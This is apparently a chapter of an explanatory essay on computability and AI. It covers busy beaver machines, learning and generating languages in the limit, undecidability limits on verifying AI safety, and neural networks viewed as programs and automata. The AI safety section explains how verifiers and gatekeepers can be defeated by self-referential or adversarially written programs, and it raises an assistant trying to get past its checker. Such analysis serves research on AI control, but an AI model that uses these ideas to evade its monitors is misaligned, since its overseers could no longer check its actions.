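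Nobody has determined the sixth busy beaver value. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt, which a contributor known as mxdys found in June 2025, takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. Here 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below, so even 10↑↑3 has about ten billion digits. The record set in 2022 is far smaller, yet it has far more digits than the cosmos has atoms (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Researchers cannot run such a machine step by step until it halts, so they look for mathematical rules that skip huge numbers of steps.

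For some machines, these rules lead to a hard problem in number theory. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, set out the case of a six-state machine called Antihydra, whose run comes down to two numbers, a and b, that start at 0 and 4:

- If b is even, a goes up by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2.
- If b is odd and a is above 0, a goes down by 1 and b becomes (3b + 3)/2.
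- If b is odd and a is 0, the machine halts.

The first few pairs are (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23) and (5, 36). Antihydra halts only if the odd values of b at some point outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even values are about equally common, a keeps climbing and halting becomes less and less likely, so researchers expect the machine to run forever, but they have no proof. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which is still open. Under that conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

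AI systems now do much of the work on the remaining machines. Dos Santos and colleagues built a system on Google's Gemini that reduced eleven more six-state machines to arithmetic problems of this kind and proved the reductions in Lean, though nobody knows whether any of the eleven halts. The number of undecided machines, counting equivalent machines as one, fell from 964 on 8 September 2026 to 797 on 30 September and 608 by 30 October. BusyBeaverWiki's September newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), credits AI solvers with much of that month's drop.

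Larger machines can encode famous mathematical problems. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is false. In September 2026, Joseph Shunia presented a 120-state machine with the same property. Two months later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis with Claude's help, as reported in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). We now know that both machines run forever, but the proof took 17 million lines of Lean.

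Even unlimited effort may not be enough to prove some values of S. Another machine, with 748 states, halts only if it finds a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. By another of Gödel's theorems, ZF can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so it can't prove the value of S(748) either. S(748) is still a definite whole number, since there are finitely many 748-state machines, but proving its value would need stronger axioms.

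### Learning a language from examples

The questions so far have been about what a given program will do. A learner has the reverse problem when it sees some strings from an unknown set and has to work out what the set is, or at least produce more strings that belong to it. In E. Mark Gold's 1967 model, a language is any set of strings, such as the valid programs of some programming language, and the learner has a list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that each appears eventually. After every string, the learner guesses which candidate is K. It identifies K in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. It doesn't have to know when it has reached that point.

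Gold proved that this is impossible even for some very simple families of languages. Suppose the candidates are sets of positive whole numbers: the even numbers alone, the even numbers and 1, the even numbers with 1 and 3, and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. The adversary reveals even numbers until the learner guesses "even numbers alone". If the learner never does, it has failed on that language. If it does, the adversary reveals 1 and then more even numbers until the learner guesses "even numbers and 1", then reveals 3, and so on. If this never ends, every number eventually appears, so K is the set of all positive whole numbers, but the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely often.

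Identifying K is difficult because examples of strings in K can never rule out a candidate that contains all of K and more. If the adversary also revealed which strings lie outside K, the learner could guess the first candidate on its list that fits everything revealed so far, because each wrong candidate ahead of K would eventually conflict with what the adversary had revealed.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, gave the learner a different task. All the candidates are infinite, and after each example the learner must output a string that the adversary hasn't shown yet. It succeeds if, after some finite point, all its outputs belong to K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list of candidates. For the sets of numbers above, this is easy, since the learner can keep outputting new even numbers without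 making a mistake, whichever set the adversary picked.

The general case takes more care, because a learner that draws its output from the first candidate that fits the examples can get stuck on a language that contains K and many strings outside it, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines how Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this. After n examples, the algorithm takes the first n candidates, builds a chain of those that fit the examples, each contained in the ones before it, and outputs a new string from the last language in the chain.

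This works because any candidate that doesn't contain K lacks some string of K, and the learner discards it once that string appears. Only finitely many candidates come before K on the list, so eventually all of those that remain contain K, and K joins the chain. Every later language in the chain lies inside K, so its strings are valid. Deciding whether one infinite language lies inside another may be impossible, but *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) notes that the result still holds if the learner can only check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate.

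The theorem does not limit how late the learner can make its last mistake. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) describes a stronger result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan for a finite list of candidates. In that case, the learner makes no more mistakes after a certain number of different examples, which depends only on the list. This is because every candidate that still fits contains all the examples so far. Once there are more examples than any finite overlap between candidates can hold, the overlap of the remaining candidates must be infinite, and any new string from it is in K.

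A valid output may still come from a small part of K. The learner that outputs only even numbers misses every odd number, even when K contains them all. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether some loss of this kind is unavoidable, and for these sets of numbers it is. Suppose the learner has a set of possible outputs at each moment, and this set must eventually stay inside K. The adversary reveals even numbers until the set contains no odd numbers, which must happen because K might be the even numbers alone. It then reveals 1, continues with even numbers until the set contains no odd number except perhaps 1, reveals 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so K is the set of all the numbers, but the learner's set repeatedly excludes all but finitely many odd numbers.

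*On the Limits of Language Generation* treats this as a trade-off between hallucination (output from outside K) and mode collapse (the loss of much of K). It proves that, for most collections of candidates, a large family of language models can't avoid both at once. A learner that also receives examples of strings outside K can avoid both, because it can identify K and then produce all of it.

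## Does undecidability prevent us from bounding an AI system's behaviour?

Rice's theorem rules out a general checker for what programs do. Because AI systems are programs, some researchers conclude that nobody can guarantee that an advanced AI system is safe. Whether this follows depends on whether the guarantee has to cover every possible program or only the systems people build.

### A harm checker would solve the halting problem

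*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) defines a superintelligence as a machine that surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. The paper calls such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. This strategy needs a function Harm(R, D) that always finishes and correctly reports whether program R harms people when run on data D.

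The proof that this function, Harm, can't exist uses a program called HaltHarm. Given a program T and an input I, HaltHarm runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful, so it causes harm exactly when T halts on I. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This proves that no checker works for all programs. To extend the result to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that the machine can simulate any Turing machine, and that its input, the state of the world, may include any program for it to run. The result also depends on how the paper defines containment. Switching the machine off for good would prevent all harm, but it doesn't count as containment because it also blocks harmless actions.

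*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, argued that containment is impossible in principle. The published version limits this claim to "total containment" and adds that approximate methods might, at best, make the error rate as small as we like, but never zero.

### A model that contradicts its verifier

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reach a similar result by another route. They assume a judge function J(i, o), which returns true if output o is acceptable for input i. A model is aligned, in their sense, if J approves its output for every input. Suppose that a verifier V could read any model's code and always determine whether the model is aligned. Someone could then build a model M′ that does the following on every input:

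1. Run V on the code of M′ itself.
2. If V reports "aligned", give an output that J rejects.
3. If V reports "misaligned", give an output that J approves.

The verifier V is wrong either way. The first step is possible because a program can copy its own code from the computer's memory. But M′ has to contain V, so the proof shows that every verifier fails on some specially built model, not that it fails on the models people train.

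### The reply from Cambridge

Many popular accounts of the 2021 paper presented it as showing that any complex AI system must have unintended consequences. Within weeks, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the theorem but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers work with particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

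CSER also disputes the assumption about simulating any Turing machine. It argues that developers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, because the problems we want it to solve aren't arbitrary. CSER still calls the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk, and doesn't claim that advanced AI will be easy to predict in practice.

The logical point is right, but developers have since made the opposite design choice and now routinely let language models write and run code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that this can make safety undecidable even for one fixed agent. The paper's example agent runs the user's input as a program, then runs a dangerous program if the first one halts. The agent is therefore dangerous on exactly the inputs that halt, so no algorithm can sort all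 its inputs into safe and dangerous ones.

We can still answer "is this agent safe on every input?", because the answer is obviously no. The difficulty arises only if the user's program can run forever. With any time limit, the agent always goes on to run the dangerous program, so every input is dangerous.

A single yes-or-no question about one system is decidable, as is any finite set of such questions, but finding the answer can still be very hard. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Certifying that this program is safe means proving Goldbach's conjecture, which is an open problem. As CSER notes, though, writing a program like this takes deliberate effort.

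### Building systems from proved parts

Melo and colleagues conclude from undecidability that developers should build a guarantee into a system instead of trying to check an arbitrary system afterwards. Developers start with a finite set of models and a finite set of operations for combining them. They prove that each model has the desired property and that each operation preserves it. Every system assembled from these in finitely many steps then has the property. These systems are enumerable, because a computer can list them in order of the number of steps, and the record of a system's assembly serves as proof that it has the property.

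This method works well for halting. A layer of a neural network carries out a fixed number of simple arithmetic operations, so it always halts, and so does any finite stack of layers.

Safety is harder to preserve because, as Franco and Gershenson point out, agents that are safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. For example, one agent might be able to write any file but not run any, while another can run the files in a folder but not write them. If the folder holds only approved programs, each agent is harmless by itself, but together they can run anything the first one writes. Connecting two agents is therefore not a safe operation without further conditions. Melo and colleagues leave composing aligned functions into language models to future work.

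If a model always halts and its input has a fixed length of L bits, a computer can also decide alignment by brute force, running the model on all 2ᴸ inputs and applying the judge to each output. This is rarely practical. For a 64-bit input, such as a black-and-white image of 8 by 8 pixels, a computer that checks a billion inputs per second would need about 580 years. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible values.

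The fixed length matters as much as the halting. Suppose a program takes any whole number and returns "bad" if the number is even, above 2 and not the sum of two primes, and "fine" otherwise. The program halts on every input, but it returns "bad" for some input only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Halting alone therefore doesn't resolve the undecidability, despite the paper's title.

### Filtering each output

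An easier method is to run the judge on each output as the model produces it. If the judge approves the output, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system returns a default output that the judge is known to approve. The result is aligned by construction for any model that halts, including M′. The verifier failed on M′ because it had to predict the output, whereas this method checks the output after M′ has produced it.

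The filter requires extra computation to run the judge every time, and the system becomes less useful the more often it returns the default. A system that always refuses would satisfy the guarantee. Melo and colleagues name Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block potentially harmful outputs of language models, as the closest practical equivalent. These classifiers learn what to block from data, so they have no formal guarantee.

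The guarantee can also fail when developers turn a model into an agent. An agent runs the model in a loop, where each output can trigger an action whose result goes into the next prompt. Even if every call to the model halts, the loop may run forever. Approving each output separately also does little to limit their combined effect, since one step could save a script and a later step could run it.

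Melo and colleagues would add a counter that stops the whole agent after a fixed number of steps, or design the model so that it eventually reaches a final state and can't leave it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) likewise finds that checking safety is undecidable over unlimited time but manageable over a short, fixed period. The limit has to be low to be of much use. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit, but a computer running a billion steps per second would take 38 million years to reach it.

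Melo and colleagues also propose a penalty for running too long. In the 2025 journal version, the agent's utility is U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with the running time t until it exceeds any possible reward. This is weaker than a counter, which stops any agent, because the penalty stops only an agent that maximises U, and whether a system pursues the objective it was given is the paper's original question. The 2024 preprint already describes such a penalty in words. Apart from the formula, the journal version mostly adds comparisons with current methods and agents. The proof and the construction are the same, and neither version reports an experiment.

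### Who supplies the judge?

Melo and colleagues assume that someone provides the judge function and call defining it the main difficulty in practice. Some judges are easy to write, such as one that checks whether a coding assistant's output parses as Python. But no judge can accept exactly the programs that are harmless when run, because HaltHarm could be one of the outputs. Even if the assistant is guaranteed to halt, the programs it writes may not, so deciding whether they are harmless is still undecidable. A judge that always finishes and never accepts a harmful program must therefore reject some harmless ones.

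Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. Any set of rules that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe program. This safe program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Finding a certificate would therefore make the program unsafe. Since the rules never approve an unsafe program, no certificate exists, and the program searches forever without performing the forbidden action. In tests on four simple certifiers, the safe program that each failed to approve was less than 1,000 characters longer than the certifier.

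A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit. No checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, about 1.6% of which were unsafe. Among the programs whose behaviour could be established for certain, a test run of 128 steps caught every unsafe one. But each of seven faster checkers was wrong about a program written to defeat it, at every time limit tested. The random programs are not a sample of what language models write, so the test-run result doesn't give an error rate for a real assistant. The checkers' failures matter if the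 assistant, or someone who controls its prompts, might try to get past the checker.

A gatekeeper that rejects some safe programs can still be useful, as long as it rejects every unsafe one and approves the programs people need. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, is a gatekeeper of this kind. It shows that a set of programs guaranteed to be safe can include useful ones. Nobody has yet shown the same for a general-purpose language model and a broad definition of harm.

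### Does finite hardware help?

Gumbau Mezquita argues, against Melo and colleagues, that the finite memory of real computers does not let us avoid undecidability. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, and first-order sentences describe such structures using "for every object" and "there is an object".

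The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine, we can write a sentence which states that the objects in a structure form a complete record of a halting run. This sentence is true in some finite structure if and only if the machine halts, so its negation is true in every finite structure if and only if the machine runs forever. If a program could list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure, we could use it to list all the machines that run forever, which is impossible.

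So no method can certify every safety property that holds across all finite hardware configurations. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that checking one fixed configuration is decidable. The impossibility comes from allowing configurations of any size. If we limit memory, only finitely many configurations remain and the theorem no longer applies.

Gumbau Mezquita considers the unlimited version relevant because an AI that rewrites itself might turn into any of these configurations. A second theorem in the paper shows that, for some methods of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every system whether its next change will preserve its safety status. This matters for a system that is free to rewrite itself, but it doesn't refute Melo and colleagues, who claim a guarantee only for systems built from approved parts. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that restricting a system to a fixed set of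 changes can avoid the problem, though it somewhat limits self-improvement.

For finite systems, the amount of work that checking takes is a more serious obstacle than undecidability. Franco and Gershenson consider agents that remember only their last L entries, each of which can take B + 1 values. A checker that can only observe how the agent responds needs at least (B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1 observations to be right about every such agent. With 40 entries of 0 or 1, that is about 1.1 trillion. If the checker can read the agent's code, the problem is still PSPACE-complete in general, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Both results describe how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with L and B, so some agents, such as those with no dangerous tools, may be easy to check at any size.

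*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines limits of this kind into a trilemma. It states that no verification method can be sound (never certify a misaligned system), complete (certify every aligned system) and tractable (finish in a time that grows only moderately with the system's size) all at once. A method can have any two of these properties.

Part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, but Agarwal notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. The relevant result for these models is that verifying neural networks is NP-hard, so no method can verify every network quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

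The other part of the argument is that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system might agree on all of them. In Agarwal's example, a system with a single weight θ takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if that number is above θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned system with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tests no input there can't distinguish them. But a verifier that can read the weight only has to compare it with 0.05. This part of the argument applies to outsiders who can only send queries to a model, not to a developer who has the weights.

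Completeness also requires a method to certify every aligned system in a class. A developer can guarantee something about one trained model without such a method, given a sound proof for that model and enough computing time to find it.

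## Is a neural network a program in the same sense?

The theorems about halting and verification are about programs, and a neural network doesn't look much like one. Its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which nobody wrote as instructions. If this difference matters, the theorems might not apply to networks.

The company Emotional Perception AI took this objection to the British courts. It wanted a patent on a music recommendation system that uses neural networks, and UK law doesn't allow patents on computer programs "as such". *Computer implemented inventions*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, summarises the company's argument that a program consists of if-then statements in which a human programmer defines exactly what the computer does, and that a network's weights are not such statements. The High Court agreed in 2023 that the network wasn't a program. The Court of Appeal disagreed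 in 2024, reasoning that the weights as a whole make a machine process information in a particular way, and that it doesn't matter who or what produced the instructions or what form they take.

The UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) confirms that a neural network is a program, which it defines as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data. According to IPPT's *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026), a digest of the judgment, this is true even if a manufacturer builds the trained weights permanently into a circuit. (The company still won its appeal, because its system also involves hardware and so isn't only a program.)

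This settles a point of patent law. The mathematical answer is similar but depends on whether we consider a single forward pass, a network run repeatedly, or a network with external memory.

### One forward pass

The following small network returns the larger of two numbers, a and b. It uses a common non-linear step called relu, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

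```
h1  = relu( 1*a - 1*b)
h2  = relu( 0*a + 1*b)
h3  = relu( 0*a - 1*b)
out = 1*h1 + 1*h2 - 1*h3
```

If a is 5 and b is 3, the first three lines give 2, 3 and 0, and the output is 5. The numbers in front of the variables are the weights. If we flip the signs of three of them (both weights in the first line, and the weight of h1 in the last), the same four lines return the smaller number instead.

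This is a program without a loop. The computer runs each line once, in order, whatever the input, so the program always halts. Larger networks have the same structure. *Compiling ML models to C for fun* represents a network as a graph in which each node is an operation on earlier results. For example, if w is 2, the next nodes could be x = 1 + w and y = 3 × w, followed by z = x + y, which is 9. Because the graph has no cycles, a compiler can put each operation after the ones it depends on and write them all out as ordinary code.

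The software that runs a language model contains loops, such as one that goes through the layers. But the architecture and the input length fix the number of repetitions in advance, and the context window (the largest number of tokens the model can take as input) limits the input length. A programmer could therefore write out every repetition and remove the loops.

The code is also short and generic. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, presents a 200-line Python script that trains a small language model and generates text with it, with no outside libraries. Karpathy writes that "everything else is just efficiency". Much the same code could run a model trained on recipes or on Python programs, with different weights. The code is like an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the weights are like the program it runs. The comparison is imperfect because no choice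 of weights can make a single forward pass loop, which rules out some computations.

On any real machine, a network's weights are finite data. For example, a billion 16-bit weights take up two gigabytes. Anyone who has the weights, the code, and the exact rules for rounding and the order of operations can compute the network's output for any input. The order matters because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A trained network is therefore a finite object with computable behaviour, and theorems about programs apply to it.

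However, a trained network lacks the readable parts and the specification that make ordinary programs easier to check. In the four-line network, we know that h1 represents how far a exceeds b, but only because someone chose the weights by hand. Nobody assigned a purpose to each of the billion weights in a trained model, and recovering a readable procedure from them is a separate research problem. Instead of a specification, developers have training data and a measure of how well the outputs fit it, but these don't settle what the network should do with inputs unlike the data.

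### Recurrent networks with exact numbers

A recurrent network feeds its results back in as inputs to its next step, so it can run for any number of steps. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved that such networks can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, if they store fractions exactly. Each unit in these networks adds up weighted values from the other units, then clips the sum to between 0 and 1.

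The network has a fixed number of units, so the contents of the machine's endless tape have to fit inside the numbers. The proof splits the tape into two stacks, one for each side of the machine's current position. A stack is a pile of symbols in which only the top one is accessible. The network stores each stack as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. A stack that holds 1, 0, 1 from the top down becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. If q is this fraction, simple arithmetic operates the stack:

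- **Reading the top symbol:** compute 4q − 2 and clip it. Here this gives 1.4375, which becomes 1. If the top symbol were 0, q would be less than 1/2 and the result would be 0.
- **Removing a 1 from the top:** compute 4q − 3. This gives 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4.
- **Adding a 0 on top:** compute q/4 + 1/4.

The fraction is always below 1/2 when the top symbol is 0 and at least 3/4 when it is 1. Because of this gap, the network can read the top symbol without having to distinguish between two almost equal numbers.

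The 1992 construction needs only 1,058 units to simulate a universal machine, which can run any program. Siegelmann and Sontag later reduced this to 886. The halting problem also applies to these networks, so no algorithm can determine, for every such network, whether a given unit will ever take the value 0.

*Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) then allowed the weights to be any real numbers, including those whose digits follow no pattern. For every set of strings, even one that no program can decide, some network of this kind recognises its members, and a single irrational weight is enough. In a simplified example, the nth base-4 digit of a weight is 3 if program number n halts and 1 if it runs forever. A network could treat this weight as a stack, remove the first n − 1 digits and read the next one to determine whether program n halts.

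Reaching the nth digit takes about n steps, which is exponential in the number of bits needed to write n. If the number of steps can grow only polynomially with the length of the input, the networks can recognise only the sets in P/poly, which are those that circuits of polynomial size can recognise, with a separate circuit for each input length. The 1994 proof stores such a series of circuits in the digits of one weight.

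The weight in the halting example exists as a number, but no algorithm can compute all its digits, so neither a programmer nor a training algorithm could set a weight to exactly that value. Siegelmann and Sontag intended real weights as a model of physical quantities, such as electrical resistance. They note that rational weights would produce the same behaviour over any finite period.

A network with finite precision has neither kind of power. Each stack symbol needs two bits, so a 64-bit fraction can hold only 32 symbols. A network with N units of b bits each has at most 2ᴺᵇ possible states, so it is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it receives input. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) cites a proof that finite-precision recurrent networks with ReLU activations are equivalent to finite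 automata.

The proof that recurrent networks are Turing-complete also puts no limit on how long they can compute between input symbols, whereas in practice they do a constant amount of work for each symbol (*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, 2023).

A finite automaton can't check whether the brackets match in texts of every length. Suppose it has a million states and reads up to a million opening brackets. The count can take a million and one values, including zero, so two counts must lead to the same state. The automaton then treats both texts alike, although they need different numbers of closing brackets. In practice, a neural network may be far from this limit, because with 32-bit numbers, a network of 1,058 units could have more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states.

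### A language model as a Markov chain

A language model also runs repeatedly, and each forward pass depends on earlier ones only through the text in the context window. (Software often stores intermediate results to save time, but it could recompute them from the text.) Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues use this in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) to show that an autoregressive model is equivalent to a finite Markov chain. A Markov chain moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here, the state is the text in the window.

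Their toy model has a vocabulary of T = 2 tokens, 0 and 1, and a context window of K = 3 tokens. The chain has 14 states, one for each possible text: two with one token, four with two and eight with three. From the state 01, it can move only to 010 or 011. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out when a new one is added, so 011 leads to 110 or 111. A table of all the transition probabilities has 14 × 14 = 196 entries, but only 28 can be above zero, two for each state.

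Zekri and colleagues trained a small network on a sequence of 40 digits, in which each new digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even or odd. They then filled in the table by prompting the network with the possible texts.

A full window stays full, so the chain eventually leaves the six shorter states for good. If every token always has a probability above zero, the chain can get from any of the eight full states to any other in three steps. In the long run, the share of time it spends in each state no longer depends on the prompt. How long this takes depends on the temperature, a setting that evens out the token probabilities when raised. The toy model settled after 300 steps at temperature 1 and after 30 at temperature 2, but had not settled after a million steps at 0.2.

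For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero transitions at about 10⁹⁶³². The model's training text had only about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, so training could have covered only a tiny fraction of the transition table. Nobody could write the table out, but the model's 175 billion weights and a short piece of code define every entry.

The theorem on how quickly the prompt's influence on the chain fades also becomes uninformative at this size. It bounds the remaining influence by a number that is multiplied by 1 − 2ε every K tokens, where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full state to another in K steps. The probabilities of reaching each of the Tᴷ full states from any given state add up to 1, so ε is at most 1/Tᴷ. This limit is 1/8 for the toy model but about 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸ for GPT-3, so the bound barely shrinks over any text a computer could generate.

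This chain never stops, whereas actual products use end markers and length limits. *The Magnitude of Categories of Texts Enriched by Language Models* (Bradley and Vigneaux, 2025) includes both in its definition of a model's possible outputs. For example, with two ordinary tokens, an end marker and room for three more tokens, a prompt has 15 possible outputs, of which seven end with the marker and eight reach the limit without it.

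Even without a length limit, we could in principle determine whether a model will ever stop on a given prompt. Under greedy decoding, each state has only one successor, so the model must either produce the end marker or return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle forever. The toy model would return to an earlier state within eight steps of filling its window. A model the size of GPT-3 could take about 10⁹⁶²⁸ steps.

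### Adding memory

All of this assumes that text which leaves the window is lost. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, instead gave a model a dictionary, which pairs names with pieces of text and can grow without limit. The system repeats three steps:

1. Software fetches the next prompt from the dictionary and inserts any stored values that the prompt refers to.
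2. The model responds to the prompt.
3. Software looks for assignments in the response, such as a new value for a stored name, and saves them in the dictionary.

The system halts when the next prompt is the word "halt". Schuurmans used it to simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Each prompt covers one state of the machine and the symbol it is reading. In state A with the symbol 0, for example, the response must make the machine write 0, move right and go to state B. Only 29 different prompts can come up, so Schuurmans tested all of them on Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with greedy decoding, to prove that the simulation works. Every response was correct. Schuurmans left the existing model's weights unchanged, whereas Siegelmann and Sontag had to choose a network's weights to make it universal.

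Other models failed to respond correctly, and Schuurmans had to avoid if-then-else instructions because the model he used didn't follow them reliably. But the task is so small that we could replace the model with a table of the 29 correct responses, and the system would still be universal. Its unlimited power comes from the memory and the loop, so its universality is little evidence of the model's own abilities.

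*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) uses the text itself as memory instead of the dictionary. The text can be longer than the context window, which starts at the beginning of the text. Each step adds the model's output to the end of the text and moves the window forward one token, so the text works as a queue. If the model copies the first token each time, ABC becomes BCA and then CAB.

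If every step adds exactly one token, the queue never grows, and the system's memory is limited to the length of its input. If some steps can add two tokens, the queue can grow and the system can simulate any Turing machine. The researchers wrote a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and checked that the model correctly applied all 2,027 rules needed to simulate the same universal machine.

The same network can be part of a finite automaton or a universal computer, depending on how the system handles text that doesn't fit in the window. Zekri and colleagues discard the oldest token when the window is full, which gives the finite automaton, while Schuurmans and colleagues keep each new token until the window reaches it, which allows universal computation. A coding agent that saves notes in files and reads them later also has memory outside its window.

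### Finite, but too large to check

Real storage is also finite, so even an agent with files is a finite automaton. Questions about what it will ever do are therefore decidable, as they are for any fixed hardware. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has 2 to the power of about 137 billion possible states, a number with about 41 billion digits. If the laptop receives no outside input and runs for more steps than that without stopping, it must have repeated a state and will never stop.

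This method needs only about twice the laptop's memory, because the checker stores just a copy of that memory and a step counter with the same number of bits. Melo and colleagues argue instead that checking a finite computer would take a much bigger one, which would in turn need an even bigger one to check it. But even the 10⁹⁶²⁸ steps for a model like GPT-3 would take more than 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ years at a billion steps per second.

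Programs are often easier to reason about if we assume that memory is unlimited. With unlimited memory, a loop that keeps adding 1 to a number clearly never stops. On a real laptop, the number would eventually fill the memory and crash the program, but working out when would require details of the machine that have nothing to do with the program's logic.

The best description of a network therefore depends on the question. Treating the network as loop-free arithmetic helps with questions about the limits of what an architecture can compute in one forward pass, or about a trained network's outputs over a range of inputs, because every operation is known in advance. The Markov chain suits questions about generated text. It gives exact answers for tiny models and defines the probabilities that researchers have to estimate for large ones. A Turing machine is the better model for an agent with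 files and tools, because only limits in the surrounding software, such as a step counter, stop the agent from computing indefinitely.

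## How many different functions can one network architecture represent?

Once the architecture is fixed, only the weights can change which function a network computes. With N weights of b bits each, there are 2ᵇᴺ ways to set the weights. Each setting gives one function, so the architecture can represent at most 2ᵇᴺ functions.

There are 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions of n bits, since each of the 2ⁿ inputs can get either answer. For inputs of 34 bits, a little over four characters of text, that is 2^(17.2 billion) functions. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has only 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so it can represent only a tiny fraction of these functions, whatever its architecture.

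This ceiling is sound but often very loose, because many settings can give the same function. Consider a threshold unit, the simplest artificial neuron, with two inputs x and y that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if ux + vy + c is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose u, v and c can each be −2, −1, 0 or 1, so each takes two bits to store. There are 64 settings and only 16 possible yes-or-no functions of x and y, so the ceiling doesn't rule out any of them. But the 64 settings give only 13 functions. Forty of the settings give the function that is always 0, while just one gives AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1.

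One of the three missing functions, the negation of AND, becomes available if c can also be 2. The other two are XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and its negation. No weights of any size produce these.

Larger networks have even more duplicates. Reordering the units within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged, and a layer of 40 units has about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orderings.

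### Cover's count for a single unit

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out exactly how many ways a threshold unit can label a set of points with 0s and 1s if its weights can be any real numbers. For p points and d adjustable weights, as *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states the theorem, the number is

2 · Σ C(p − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1,

where C(p − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from p − 1. The points must be in general position, which for points in a plane means that no three lie on a line. The constant c counts as a weight, because it acts like the weight of an extra input that is always 1. So d is 3 for points in a plane.

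The four possible inputs to the unit above are the corners of a square. With p = 4 and d = 3, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 functions. To see why XOR is missing, we can write down what it requires:

- c ≤ 0, for the input (0, 0)
- u + c > 0, for (1, 0)
- v + c > 0, for (0, 1)
- u + v + c ≤ 0, for (1, 1)

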